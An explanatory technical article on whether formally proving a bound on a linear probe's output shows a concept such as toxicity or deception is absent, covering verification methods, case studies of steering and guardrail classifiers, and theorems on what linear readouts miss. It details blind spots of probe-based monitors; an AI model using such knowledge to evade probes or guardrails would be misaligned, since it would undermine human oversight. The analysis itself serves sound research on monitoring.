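# Whether bounding a linear probe's output certifies that a concept is absent

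## What a bound on a probe's output says

A neural network transforms its input in a series of layers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and each of its layers produces one such list per token position. Training determines these numbers but doesn't label what they represent, so researchers often fit a second, much simpler model to the activations to learn what the network has registered about its input. A linear probe is a very simple model of this kind. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, plus a constant, and is fitted on labelled examples so that the total is high when a concept is present, such as toxicity in a text or deception in a model's answer, and low when it is not.

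Neural network verification develops software that proves statements about a network for every input in a stated set, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A verifier might prove that a toxicity probe's output stays low on every input in the set. Whether this shows that toxicity is absent throughout the set depends on what "absent" means and on how the probe relates to the concept.

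Let h(x) be the activation that input x produces at the chosen layer, w the probe's weights and b its constant. The probe's score is w·h(x) + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus the constant. The user picks a threshold t and treats a score at or above t as a detection. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) defines a probe more generally as a classifier that maps a network's intermediate representations to some property, and points out that the classifier's measured performance depends on the probe and the labelled dataset as well as on the network. So a "deception probe" is strictly a probe for whatever separated the two sets of examples that its makers labelled.

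The input region X is the set over which the proof runs. It may be a set of inputs or a set of activations. A probe bound is a proof that

w·h(x) + b < t for every x in X.

For images, X is usually a small box around one image, containing every version in which no pixel has changed by more than some ε. This doesn't carry over to text, because a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. Checking every possible text is also impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length, and that a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try a number of sequences proportional to the total. With the 50,257 tokens of the language model GPT-2 (2019), there are about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens.

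Verifiers of language models tend to work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input, and let them vary within a box. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes that extend 0.001 to 0.002 in each direction, which it estimates is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. The only text whose embeddings lie in a box that small is the original, so a proof over the box covers no other text. Some verifiers are tested on larger regions. The safeNLP benchmark, for example, uses the smallest box that encloses the embeddings of a sentence and all its generated rewordings.

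### How a verifier proves the bound

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of the task, which is to append to the network a function that turns its output into a single number, then prove that the number is positive for every x in the region. Putting a probe bound in this form takes almost no extra work. We cut the network off at the probed layer, attach w and b as a final linear layer, and prove that t − (w·h(x) + b) is positive for every x in the region.

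*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states that an exact solution is available when the network, the input constraints and the output constraints are all piecewise-linear. A linear probe on a ReLU network meets this condition when the inputs range over a box. The ReLU function, which many networks use, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so once the verifier fixes which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the computation is linear. But with n ReLUs there are up to 2^n patterns of zero and non-zero outputs. The problem is NP-complete, so a verifier that always reaches an answer needs exponential time in the worst case (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

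It takes less computation to find a number that the score provably cannot exceed, even if the score never reaches it. Interval bound propagation works forward, using the range of each input to compute a range for each number in the next layer, and so on up to the probe. Linear bound propagation works backward. It starts with the score as an expression in the last activation, rewrites that as an expression in the layer before, and continues until only the input is left. Linear layers can be substituted exactly, but a nonlinear function has to be enclosed between two straight lines, which loosens the bound. For a ReLU whose input z ranges over [−1, 1], the standard upper line is (z + 1)/2, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, where the ReLU's true value is 0. The propagation ends with a linear expression in the input, whose maximum over a box of half-width ε is the value at the centre plus ε times the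 sum of the absolute coefficients.

*Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that linear bound propagation introduces no error on compositions of linear functions. Because the probe is linear, all the slack in the bound on its output comes from the network that feeds it.

If the resulting bound is too high to prove the property, the verifier can use branch-and-bound. It splits the range of some neuron in two and bounds each half separately, where the straight lines fit more closely, and repeats this until every piece passes or time runs out. For ReLU networks, the natural place to split is zero. Shi and colleagues extended the technique to other functions, including those in vision transformers. On one small network built from sine functions, the share of properties verified rose from 4% to 60%.

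### A sound bound and a tight one

For example, a network could have one input x between −1 and 1 and an activation of two numbers, h₁ = x + 1 and h₂ = x. A probe with weights w = (1, −2) and constant b = −1 would then have the score h₁ − 2h₂ − 1.

Interval propagation finds that h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [−1, 1], so the activation lies in the box [0, 2] × [−1, 1]. The score is greatest at the corner (2, −1), where it equals 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. But the network never produces this corner, because every input gives h₂ = h₁ − 1, so h₂ is 1 when h₁ is 2. Along the line of activations that do occur, the score simplifies to 1 − h₁, and its maximum is 1, at h₁ = 0. If the threshold is 2, the box alone is too loose to prove the bound, but adding the constraint h₂ = h₁ − 1 is enough. Backward substitution includes this constraint automatically because it writes the score in terms of the input x, as (x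 + 1) − 2x − 1 = −x, which never exceeds 1 on the region.

Both 3 and 1 are sound bounds, since neither lies below the true maximum, but only 1 is tight. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) defines soundness and tightness for quantities read linearly from one attention head, such as the projection on a probe direction. An attention head is a component that moves information between token positions in a transformer, the architecture of most language models. In the paper, a certificate is any number guaranteed to be at least the worst case, and its gap is how far it lies above the worst case. Soundness makes the certificate a proof, but the proof is useful only if the gap is small enough.

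When a loose method fails to prove a bound, the result is therefore "unknown", not "false", because the bound may still hold. Ataei observes that existing verifiers for attention come with no guarantee on how loose they are, so a user can't tell whether a weak certificate comes from a loose verifier or a fragile model.

Sound bounds can be very loose. Vorobyov and Ilyushin built a version of linear bound propagation that uses plain intervals for some intermediate layers, and compared it with the standard version on classifiers of handwritten digits. Both versions gave sound bounds, which agreed to within a ten-millionth with two layers but differed by as much as 5.6 with four and 792 with six. On GPT-2 small, Ataei's method gave tighter bounds than standard linear bound propagation on every attention head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. These bounds covered one head at a time, with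 perturbations applied directly to that head's input.

A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong verdicts if its implementation has bugs. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one benchmark that consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that claims to prove any of them probably has a bug.

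### How large a network current verifiers handle

The networks entered in the 2025 competition were mostly small. Kaulen and colleagues list an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,000 parameters, image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million, and the safeNLP sentence classifiers with about 4,000. The largest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The vision transformer benchmark used models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which its proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow. The verifiers did not necessarily solve the problems posed on these networks, and parameter count can overstate a problem's difficulty, since some of the VGG16 properties vary only a single pixel.

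Memory is one obstacle, because during branch-and-bound the verifier stores adjustable slopes for the straight lines at every neuron in thousands of subproblems at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured about 1.5 gigabytes of these slopes for a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights.

Among the studies of language models, Zhang and colleagues' used the largest models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They mostly bounded attention patterns, to check whether the token a head attends to most stays the same across the region. In the first layer of GPT-2 small they certified 70.2% of cases, and an intensive search for counterexamples showed that at most 72.7% could be certified. In the second layer they certified 47.9%, with an upper limit of 78.1%. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, with a region half as wide, they certified 41.1%, with an upper limit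 of 90.9%, taking roughly 45 minutes per sample. They also bounded the final output of GPT-2 small, whose scores for the next token are themselves linear readouts of the last activation. They proved that the top prediction stayed first among the twenty most likely tokens in 45 of 50 samples, and first in the entire vocabulary in 20 of 50.

"Provably" needs qualification because, beyond the first layer, the calculation includes an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling and then enlarge by a safety factor. They class the results as sound, and their search found no counterexample in 450 attempts. But a sampled estimate can be too small, so results that rest on one are strong evidence rather than proof. Bounding a probe's output deep inside a language model, over a region that contains many real sentences, would go well beyond these results.

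### Three meanings of "the concept is absent"

Even if we can bound the probe's output, the claim that the concept is absent could mean three things. It could mean that the property does not hold of the input or the situation, for example that the text is not toxic or the model is not deceiving anyone. It could mean that the activations carry no information about the property. Or it could mean that the model does not use the property in producing its output. Some of these can easily be true while others are false. For example, a model may represent toxicity in detail while reading a harmless text, and may not use that representation when it writes its answer.

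A bound on a probe's output is not evidence that the activations lack information about the concept. Belinkov describes training a probe as a way of estimating the mutual information between activation and property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Belinkov also notes that researchers often take low probing performance as a sign that the representation lacks the property. But low performance means poor accuracy over a labelled dataset, whereas a probe bound concerns low scores, and an accurate probe gives low scores to every input that lacks the concept. If anything, a probe whose low scores can be trusted is evidence that the activations do carry the information, because the probe could not work without it.

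The small network above makes the same point. Its second activation, h₂, equals x. Anyone who sees the activation knows the input completely, including every property the input has, and the score stays below 2 all the same. To show that information is missing, one would need a result about every possible readout, nonlinear ones included, over a population of inputs in which the concept sometimes occurs and sometimes does not. (Where the concept never varies there is nothing to predict, and the mutual information is zero whatever the activations contain.)

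A bound on a probe's output is even further from showing whether the model uses the concept. A model uses a concept if changing how the concept is represented changes the model's output. Belinkov calls the disconnect between probe and model a main limitation of probing, because the model is trained before the probe and a successful probe doesn't show that the model relies on what the probe found. A bound on the probe's score has the same limitation, since it doesn't involve the model's output. The probe may read a direction that has no effect on later layers. To get evidence about use, an experimenter has to change how the activation encodes the concept and observe the model's output. Guaranteeing that the model doesn't use the concept would require a proof that such changes leave the output the same across the whole region.

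### The linking premise

That leaves absence from the input or situation, which is what someone who monitors a model for toxicity or deception normally cares about. Here a valid argument does exist, but it needs a second premise:

- Probe bound: every x in X scores below t.
- Linking premise: whenever the concept is present at some x in X, that x scores at or above t.
- Conclusion: the concept is present nowhere in X.

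A verifier supplies the bound and has no access to the linking premise, which mentions a concept that appears nowhere in the network's equations.

Once the bound holds, every input in X scores below t, so the linking premise is true on X exactly when no input in X has the concept, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to establish. The scores in X therefore cannot support the premise. Support has to come from elsewhere, such as an account of how the network encodes the concept, or labelled cases outside X together with a reason to think that X resembles them.

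Choosing a different threshold does not solve this problem. A higher t makes the bound easier to prove, and in the example the bound follows from the box alone for any t above 3. But it also makes the linking premise harder to satisfy, since every input with the concept must now reach that higher score. Lowering t has the opposite effects. A bound reported without evidence about how inputs with the concept score relative to the same threshold leaves the linking premise unsupported.

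Probes make two kinds of error, with very different consequences here. A false alarm is an input that lacks the concept but scores at or above t. In the example, suppose t is 0.5 and the concept is absent at x = −0.8, where the score is 0.8. The bound is then false, so no sound verifier will prove it, however tight its method. The user doesn't get a proof they wanted, but they aren't led to a false conclusion.

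A miss is an input that has the concept and scores below t. If t is 2 again and the concept is present at x = 0.5, where the score is −0.5, the verifier still correctly proves the bound, but this one miss makes it false to conclude that the concept is absent from the region. Computing the bound more tightly would not reveal the miss, because the calculation contains no error.

A probe's quality is usually summarized by its accuracy on a test set, which counts both false alarms and misses. Only misses undermine the linking premise, so the relevant measure is the miss rate at the threshold used in the proof, and even that is an average. If a probe catches all of 1,000 independent test cases where the concept is present, its miss rate on inputs drawn in the same way could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A verified region instead contains every point in a set that somebody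 chose, often including vectors that no real input produces, and the premise has to hold at each point where the concept is present.

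## Proofs already carried out on learned readouts

Most verification work concerns quantities that the network itself computes, such as its final output or the attention weights that Zhang and colleagues bounded in GPT-2. A few studies have instead verified properties defined on a readout trained to recognize a concept, so each had to address the linking premise.

### The Audi steering network

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) studies a network from Audi that takes a camera image and proposes the next waypoint and orientation for a car. Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. The steering condition is easy to write as linear inequalities on the network's output. The road condition is much harder to write, because nobody can say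 which combinations of millions of pixel values show a right-hand bend.

They solved this by using the network's own activations to recognize the bend. They took images labelled by a person (or some other oracle) and trained a second network, which they call an input property characterizer, to predict the label from the activation at a layer close to the output. The characterizer is a nonlinear probe, but the proof would work the same way with a linear one. A solver then searches for an activation at which the characterizer outputs 1, for "bends right", while the network's remaining layers produce a far-left waypoint. Both outputs depend only on this activation, so the solver can ignore the earlier layers. If no such activation exists, the network never steers far left on an image that the characterizer classifies as a right bend.

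Proving that no activation has both a characterizer output of 1 and a far-left waypoint amounts to bounding a probe, because it means the characterizer outputs 0 on every activation that leads to a far-left waypoint. The input region X is the set of these activations, and we want to conclude that none of them comes from a right-hand bend.

The linking premise is that the characterizer outputs 1 on every right-hand bend, which Cheng and colleagues openly assume. They require the characterizer to classify every training image correctly, and then assume what they call perfect generalization, meaning that for every possible input, the characterizer outputs 1 if and only if the input has the property. The proof needs only the part of this assumption that rules out misses, since false alarms just make it harder.

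Cheng and colleagues also had to choose which activations the solver should consider. They ran the training images through the network, recorded the activations, and enclosed them in a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces. In the simplest case this is a box. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6 on the training images, the proof covers only values in that interval. Considering every vector of the right length would be sound, since every image produces one of them, but far too conservative. They report that starting from all images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and propagating bounds forward always produces counterexamples unlike anything a car would see, such as images without textures, which experts reject.

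The box was often too loose, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. A constraint of this kind tightened the bound in the small example network.

An image captured on the road may produce an activation outside the polyhedron, where the proof doesn't apply. A monitor therefore checks each activation while the car is driving and raises a warning if it falls outside. But if the road bends right and the characterizer fails to recognize the bend, the activation can still lie well inside the polyhedron, and the monitor then gives no warning.

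The layers near the output contained only ReLUs and batch normalization, which an exact solver can handle. Cheng and colleagues used training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, with varying weather and lanes, to prove that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. The proof assumes that the network generalizes perfectly and that the activation stays inside the polyhedron. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on a right bend, which is arguably the more likely mistake. They suspect the network itself is at fault. Because the solver was exact, the failure most likely means that some activation in the polyhedron violates the property, although there may be no real image that produces that activation.

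### The probability of a missed input

Cheng and colleagues also considered what remains of the proof if the characterizer makes mistakes. Every image falls into one of four cases, to which they assign probabilities:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | α | β |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

The proof covers images in which the characterizer reports a right bend. When the characterizer correctly reports no right bend, the property doesn't apply, because it concerns only right bends. The remaining case, which has probability γ, is an image that shows a right bend the characterizer misses. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the proof gives a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network doesn't steer far left on any training image of a right bend that the characterizer missed.

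A high value of 1 − γ can be misleading when the concept is rare. Suppose that 2% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses half of them. Then γ is 1% and the guarantee holds with probability 99%, even though the proof leaves out half of all right bends. The miss rate, γ/(α + γ), is 50%. A characterizer that never outputs 1 would have a γ of 2%, for a guarantee of 98%, and the proof would be trivial because there would be no activations to check. Cheng and colleagues give no estimate of γ for the Audi network.

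Misses also seem likely to cluster where the network steers badly, because the characterizer and the steering output depend on the same activation. If the earlier layers give a right bend an activation that resembles one for a left bend, the network steers left and the characterizer outputs 0, so the proof doesn't cover the image on which the network fails.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid part of this problem by using a separate "specification network" that takes the image itself as input. To prove that a driving network slows down at stop signs, one trains a stop sign detector and proves that the driving network decelerates whenever the detector finds a sign. Xie and colleagues advise training the detector on different data from the driving network, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors.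 The detector may still miss some signs, so the link between its output and the presence of a sign remains an assumption. A readout of the network's own activations can't be this independent, because it shares every layer up to the one it reads.

For some properties, Cheng and colleagues could not train a usable characterizer. Their classifier for detecting traffic in adjacent lanes from the late activations did barely better than chance. They explain this with information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that reduces a large input to a small output tends to discard information unrelated to the output. Traffic in the next lane may be irrelevant to the task of a network that only has to follow the road.

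This is plausible, but one failed classifier is weak evidence that the information is gone, since a different classifier might still detect it. Whether or not the information is gone, the failure is a problem for a proof. If half of all images contained such traffic and the characterizer guessed at random, γ would be 25%. Cheng and colleagues claimed no proof for this property and suggested looking for counterexamples instead.

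### Verdicts relative to a concept map

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) define a specification language in which a statement such as "wheels are more strongly present than ears" is true or false only relative to a concept map, a readout supplied by the user that assigns each concept a strength on each input. They note that the semantics is only as valid as this map. They built theirs from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by averaging its embeddings of many captions that mention a concept and measuring how closely an image's embedding aligned with the resulting direction. To analyse a separate image classifier, ResNet18, they fitted an affine map from its activations to CLIP's, which accounted for about 79% of the variance on test images. They then tried to prove properties such as "if the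 classifier predicts truck, wheels are stronger than ears", selecting only those that held on over 95% of the training images. They found counterexamples for CLIP itself in every region they tried, while the properties held for ResNet18 only in small regions, and each box in which every property held contained only one input. In a follow-up, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used statistics instead of proof, applying the same kind of concept comparison to detect the classifier's errors at run time with about 80% accuracy.

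### Trying to prove the link for toxicity

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, studied guardrail classifiers, which screen the text going into or out of a language model for harmful content. They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, the language model turns the text into a single activation x, and a linear head computes

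f(x) = σ(w·x + b),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function, converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of scores. The head is thus a linear probe with a sigmoid on top. One difference from an ordinary probe is that Kezins and colleagues trained the language model together with the head, so training pushed the activations to make toxicity linearly readable. If anything, this should make misses rarer than for a probe fitted to a model that somebody trained for another purpose.

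The property to be proved was that every activation in a "harmful region" R scores above a threshold τ. R is a box enclosing the activations that the classifier produced on 10,000 harmful texts from the ToxiGen dataset.

Suppose the box lets each coordinate xᵢ vary between lᵢ and uᵢ. The score is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ plus a constant, and each term depends on only one coordinate, so we can minimize the terms separately. If wᵢ is positive, the term is smallest when xᵢ = lᵢ, and if wᵢ is negative, when xᵢ = uᵢ. The lowest score in the box is therefore

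z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

Because σ is increasing, the lowest value of f over the box is σ(z_min), and the box passes if and only if σ(z_min) > τ. This check takes one pass through the coordinates, and it is exact because the worst-case point lies in the box and there is no network between the region and the head to loosen the bound. To fit the data more closely, Kezins and colleagues rotated the box to line up with the directions in which the activations vary most. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the result is still exact.

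The property they tried to prove is a form of the linking premise. It requires scores to stay above a threshold τ on R, a region of activations that are supposed to represent toxicity, whereas a probe bound requires scores to stay below a threshold. Suppose we want to show that toxicity is absent from another region, X. If R contained every toxic activation in X, the property would guarantee the linking premise for X, that any toxic activation there scores above τ. A probe bound keeping all scores in X below τ would then show that X contains no toxic activations.

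Without the assumption about R, the two proofs together establish only that X and R do not overlap, because no activation can score both above and below τ. This implies that toxicity is absent from X only to the extent that R captures toxicity.

Kezins and colleagues tested how well the boxes covered new toxic texts by building them from 9,900 of these texts and counting how many of the remaining 100 fell inside. GPT-2's box captured 83%, but Llama's captured only 23%. Drawing several smaller boxes around clusters of activations raised Llama's figure to at most 28% and lowered GPT-2's to roughly 61%. So even if the proof had succeeded for Llama's single box, about three quarters of new toxic texts would have fallen outside it. GPT-2's single box had a precision of only 56%, so it also enclosed many harmless texts. Even a classifier that made no mistakes would fail the property on such a box,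 because it would give those harmless texts low scores.

### Why every box failed

No configuration of boxes passed for any of the three models. Kezins and colleagues tried single and clustered boxes, each at two thresholds. They chose the "optimal" threshold τ* to best balance catching harmful texts and avoiding false alarms. The "pessimistic" threshold τ_pess is the lowest score of any harmful text in an evaluation set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The table also gives coverages from a probabilistic version of the test, explained below.

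| Model | AUC | τ* | τ_pess | Lowest score of a harmful prompt | Coverage at τ* | Coverage at τ_pess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.9560 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.8229 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9937 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.003 | 80% | 80% |

Llama failed despite an AUC of 0.9937. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Llama also flagged all 100 harmful texts in the evaluation set at its threshold of 0.80. Because the AUC is an average over pairs of texts, it can be high even when the box contains a low-scoring point, and one such point makes the property false.

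Some of the low-scoring points were real texts. When Kezins and colleagues scored the 10,000 harmful prompts, each model gave at least one of them a score below both of its thresholds, with minimum scores of 0.002 to 0.070. The two examples they print are lists of sexist and anti-Chinese statements, so at least these two are not borderline. A box that encloses all 10,000 activations must contain the lowest-scoring one, so the single boxes had to fail, and scoring the prompts would have shown this without a verifier. The same may not be true of the clustered boxes, because the clustering method can leave outlying texts out of every cluster.

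A box can also fail at a point that no text produces. At the worst-case point, every coordinate takes the least favourable value in its range at once, and no single prompt need come close to this. On the box [0, 2] × [−1, 1], the probe in the earlier example, with weights (1, −2) and constant −1, has its lowest score at the corner (0, 1), where the score is 0 − 2 − 1 = −3 and the sigmoid gives about 0.05. But the activations that the network produces never score below −1, where the sigmoid gives about 0.27. With τ = 0.1, the box fails even though every real activation passes. A box rotated to lie along the line of real activations would avoid this corner, but activations in a language model vary in far more directions, and rotation can't remove all the points that no text produces.

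Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't turn a worst-case activation back into text, so a failed box alone isn't evidence that some toxic text gets past the classifier. Their evidence for that came from scoring the prompts.

### Probabilities in place of guarantees

As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the harmful activations, which is a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. So if a component of the mixture has mean μ and covariance Σ, its scores before the sigmoid have mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. The share of the component that lies above the threshold is

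1 − Φ( (ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − (w·μ + b)) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

where ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the threshold before the sigmoid and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over the components by weight gives the coverage. At τ*, it was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

These figures are shares of the fitted distribution, which can differ considerably from the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches. At τ*, BERT had a coverage of 55% but caught 86% of the harmful texts in the evaluation set, while Llama had a coverage of 80% and caught 100%. Llama's mixture was also cruder than the others because Kezins and colleagues ignored the correlations between coordinates, which would have taken far more data to fit than they had. They warn that this may understate how widely the activations spread.

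In those two cases the coverage was lower than the measured performance, but it can also be too high. At τ_pess, BERT's coverage rounds to 100%, yet at least one harmful prompt in the construction set scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. This can happen because the fitted distribution puts almost no probability on low scores.

Whether they use boxes or mixtures, these calculations take so little compute because they start from activations and leave out the encoder, the part of the model that turns text into an activation. Cheng and colleagues also skipped the early layers, but their monitor checks each image's activation as it arrives. To apply a certificate for R to a new text, one would similarly have to run the encoder and check that the activation is in R. The encoder may still place a toxic text outside R or a harmless one inside it.

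*NLP Verification* (2024) describes the same problem, which it calls the embedding gap, for regions built around sentence embeddings. Because the embedding cannot be inverted, it is hard to know which sentences a verified region contains, and some may belong to the opposite class. Kezins and colleagues add that a kind of harm missing from the construction set, such as facilitating self-harm, gets no verified region.

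## What theorems say a linear readout can miss

With better training, Kezins and colleagues' toxicity classifiers might have missed fewer cases. But there are concepts that no linear probe can detect reliably, however much data it is trained on, even though the activation determines them completely.

### A concept that holds when exactly one activation is 1

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, each 0 or 1, and the four combinations are equally likely. The concept is present when exactly one of the two numbers is 1.

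| h₁ | h₂ | Concept | Best linear probe | ReLU(h₁ + h₂) − 2·ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | present | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | present | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | absent | 0.5 | 0 |

The best linear probe here is the one with the lowest mean squared error when the target is 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Both its weights are zero, and it always outputs 0.5. For any weights, the scores w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b over the two rows where the concept is present, and to the same total over the two rows where it is absent. The average score is therefore the same whether the concept is present or absent, so letting the score vary only adds error.

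With a threshold of 0.6, a verifier can prove the probe bound immediately. The bound holds for every vector, not just these four activations, because the score doesn't depend on the activation. Yet the concept is present in half of the cases, and the formula in the last column recovers it exactly. That formula needs only two ReLUs, so the network's next layer could compute it.

Any linear probe that scores below the threshold t on both rows where the concept is absent misses at least one row where it is present. The scores on the first two rows add up to less than 2t, so the scores on the other two do too, and at least one of those must be below t.

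### A perfect probe with a bound proved elsewhere

Any test would expose a probe that always outputs 0.5 as useless, so nobody would trust it. But a probe can pass every test and still fail in the region where the proof applies.

Suppose there are two types of input, A and B, which might be texts in two different languages. The network encodes the concept differently in each:

- On type A, h₁ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. h₂ is 0 or 1 for some unrelated reason.
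- On type B, h₁ is always 0. h₂ is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

A linear probe fitted to type A learns the weights (1, 0) and the constant 0, and makes no mistakes on inputs of that type. On type B its score is always 0, so a verifier can prove that the score stays below 0.5 on every input of type B, including those where the concept is present. The tests on type A seem to support the linking premise, but it is false on type B.

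A monitor like the one Cheng and colleagues used for the steering network would not detect the problem, because both activations that type B produces, (0, 0) and (0, 1), also occur on type A.

### Three claims of different strength

A second linear probe, reading h₂, would have worked perfectly on type B, whereas no linear probe works in the exactly-one example. It therefore helps to separate three claims, from the weakest evidence of absence to the strongest:

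1. One particular probe scores below t throughout the region.
2. No linear readout predicts the concept better than a constant guess.
3. No readout of any kind predicts the concept better than a constant guess.

The third claim implies the second. The first doesn't follow from either, since low scores are not the same as poor predictions. On type B, only the first claim is true. In the exactly-one example, the first and second are true if we measure prediction by squared error, but the third is false. A verifier that bounds a probe proves only the first.

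### When no linear readout beats a constant

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) gives a simple test for the second claim. A linear predictor has the form Wx + b, where x is the activation, and a loss function measures how bad a prediction is given the true label. Linear guardedness holds if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

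A theorem shows that linear guardedness holds if and only if the mean activation is the same for every class. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means that the average activation is the same with the concept as without it.

Equal means are sufficient because of convexity. Let μₖ be the mean activation of class k. Replacing every activation in a class by the class mean can only lower the expected loss of a linear predictor, so

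expected loss ≥ Σₖ P(class k) · L(Wμₖ + b, k).

If every μₖ equals the same vector μ, the right-hand side is the expected loss of always predicting Wμ + b. So for every linear predictor, some constant prediction does at least as well.

To see why equal means are also necessary, consider logistic regression with two classes. Let p be the share of inputs with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations with and without it. The best constant guess assigns probability p to the concept. If we start from this guess, with all weights at zero, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

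p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

If the class means differ, the gradient of the loss at the constant predictor isn't zero, so a small step against the gradient gives a linear predictor with lower loss. *LEACE* proves this for any number of classes.

In the exactly-one example, both class means are (0.5, 0.5), so linear guardedness holds, but on type B the means are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so it doesn't. The theorem is only about means, so activations that satisfy it can still differ a great deal between classes. For example, a concept could be present at every point of a circle and absent at its centre.

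The theorem also shows that a small edit can achieve linear guardedness. A linear edit x → Px + c makes the two means equal exactly when P(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0, so removing one direction is enough for a binary concept. *LEACE* gives a formula for the edit that achieves guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. To erase 18 parts of speech from one layer of BERT, it removed only 17 dimensions, so anything the other dimensions encode nonlinearly may survive.

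A linear classifier can beat chance even when a concept is linearly guarded. In the exactly-one example, the rule "present if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5" gets three of the four rows right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error rate is not a convex loss. The sum h₁ + h₂ averages 1 whether or not the concept is present, but when the concept is absent the sum is either 0 or 2, and a threshold can separate the 0 from the other values. The rule's only error is a false positive at (1, 1), so it could support a valid proof of absence, but only over a region that excludes that point.

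### What a second classifier can recover

Activations usually feed into further computation, so we also want to know what a later classifier can recover from them. Developers commonly erase a concept such as gender from the activations, then train a linear classifier on the result for another task, such as predicting a person's profession. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) asked whether the predicted professions could still reveal gender.

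They measure this with V-information, which is how much the best predictor in a family V reduces the expected log loss compared with the best constant prediction. Their main definition of guardedness requires the V-information to be less than some small ε.

If the second classifier has only two possible outputs, they prove that its output also provides less than ε of V-information about the concept. The proof assumes that V is the family of predictors that output one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a flat boundary the activation lies on. A binary linear classifier's output also depends only on which side of a flat boundary the activation lies on, so predicting gender from that output amounts to applying a member of V to the activation. If every member of V gains less than ε of information from the activation, then every member also gains less than ε from the classifier's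 output.

Equal class means do not guarantee this assumption. In the exactly-one example, the rule h₁ + h₂ > 0.5 predicts the concept far better than a constant does, so the data is not guarded against V for small ε. The rule's output also leaks the concept, which is always absent when the output is "no" and present with probability 2/3 when it is "yes".

Ravfogel and colleagues give a similar result for accuracy. Suppose the concept is present in half of all cases, and no linear classifier predicts it with accuracy more than ε above 50%. Then a linear binary classifier's rate of "yes" outputs can differ by at most 2ε between cases with and without the concept. Otherwise, using that classifier to predict the concept would give an accuracy above 50% + ε. The rate of "no" outputs differs by the same amount, so the two differences total at most 4ε. The exactly-one example reaches this limit,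 with ε = 0.25 and a total difference of 1.

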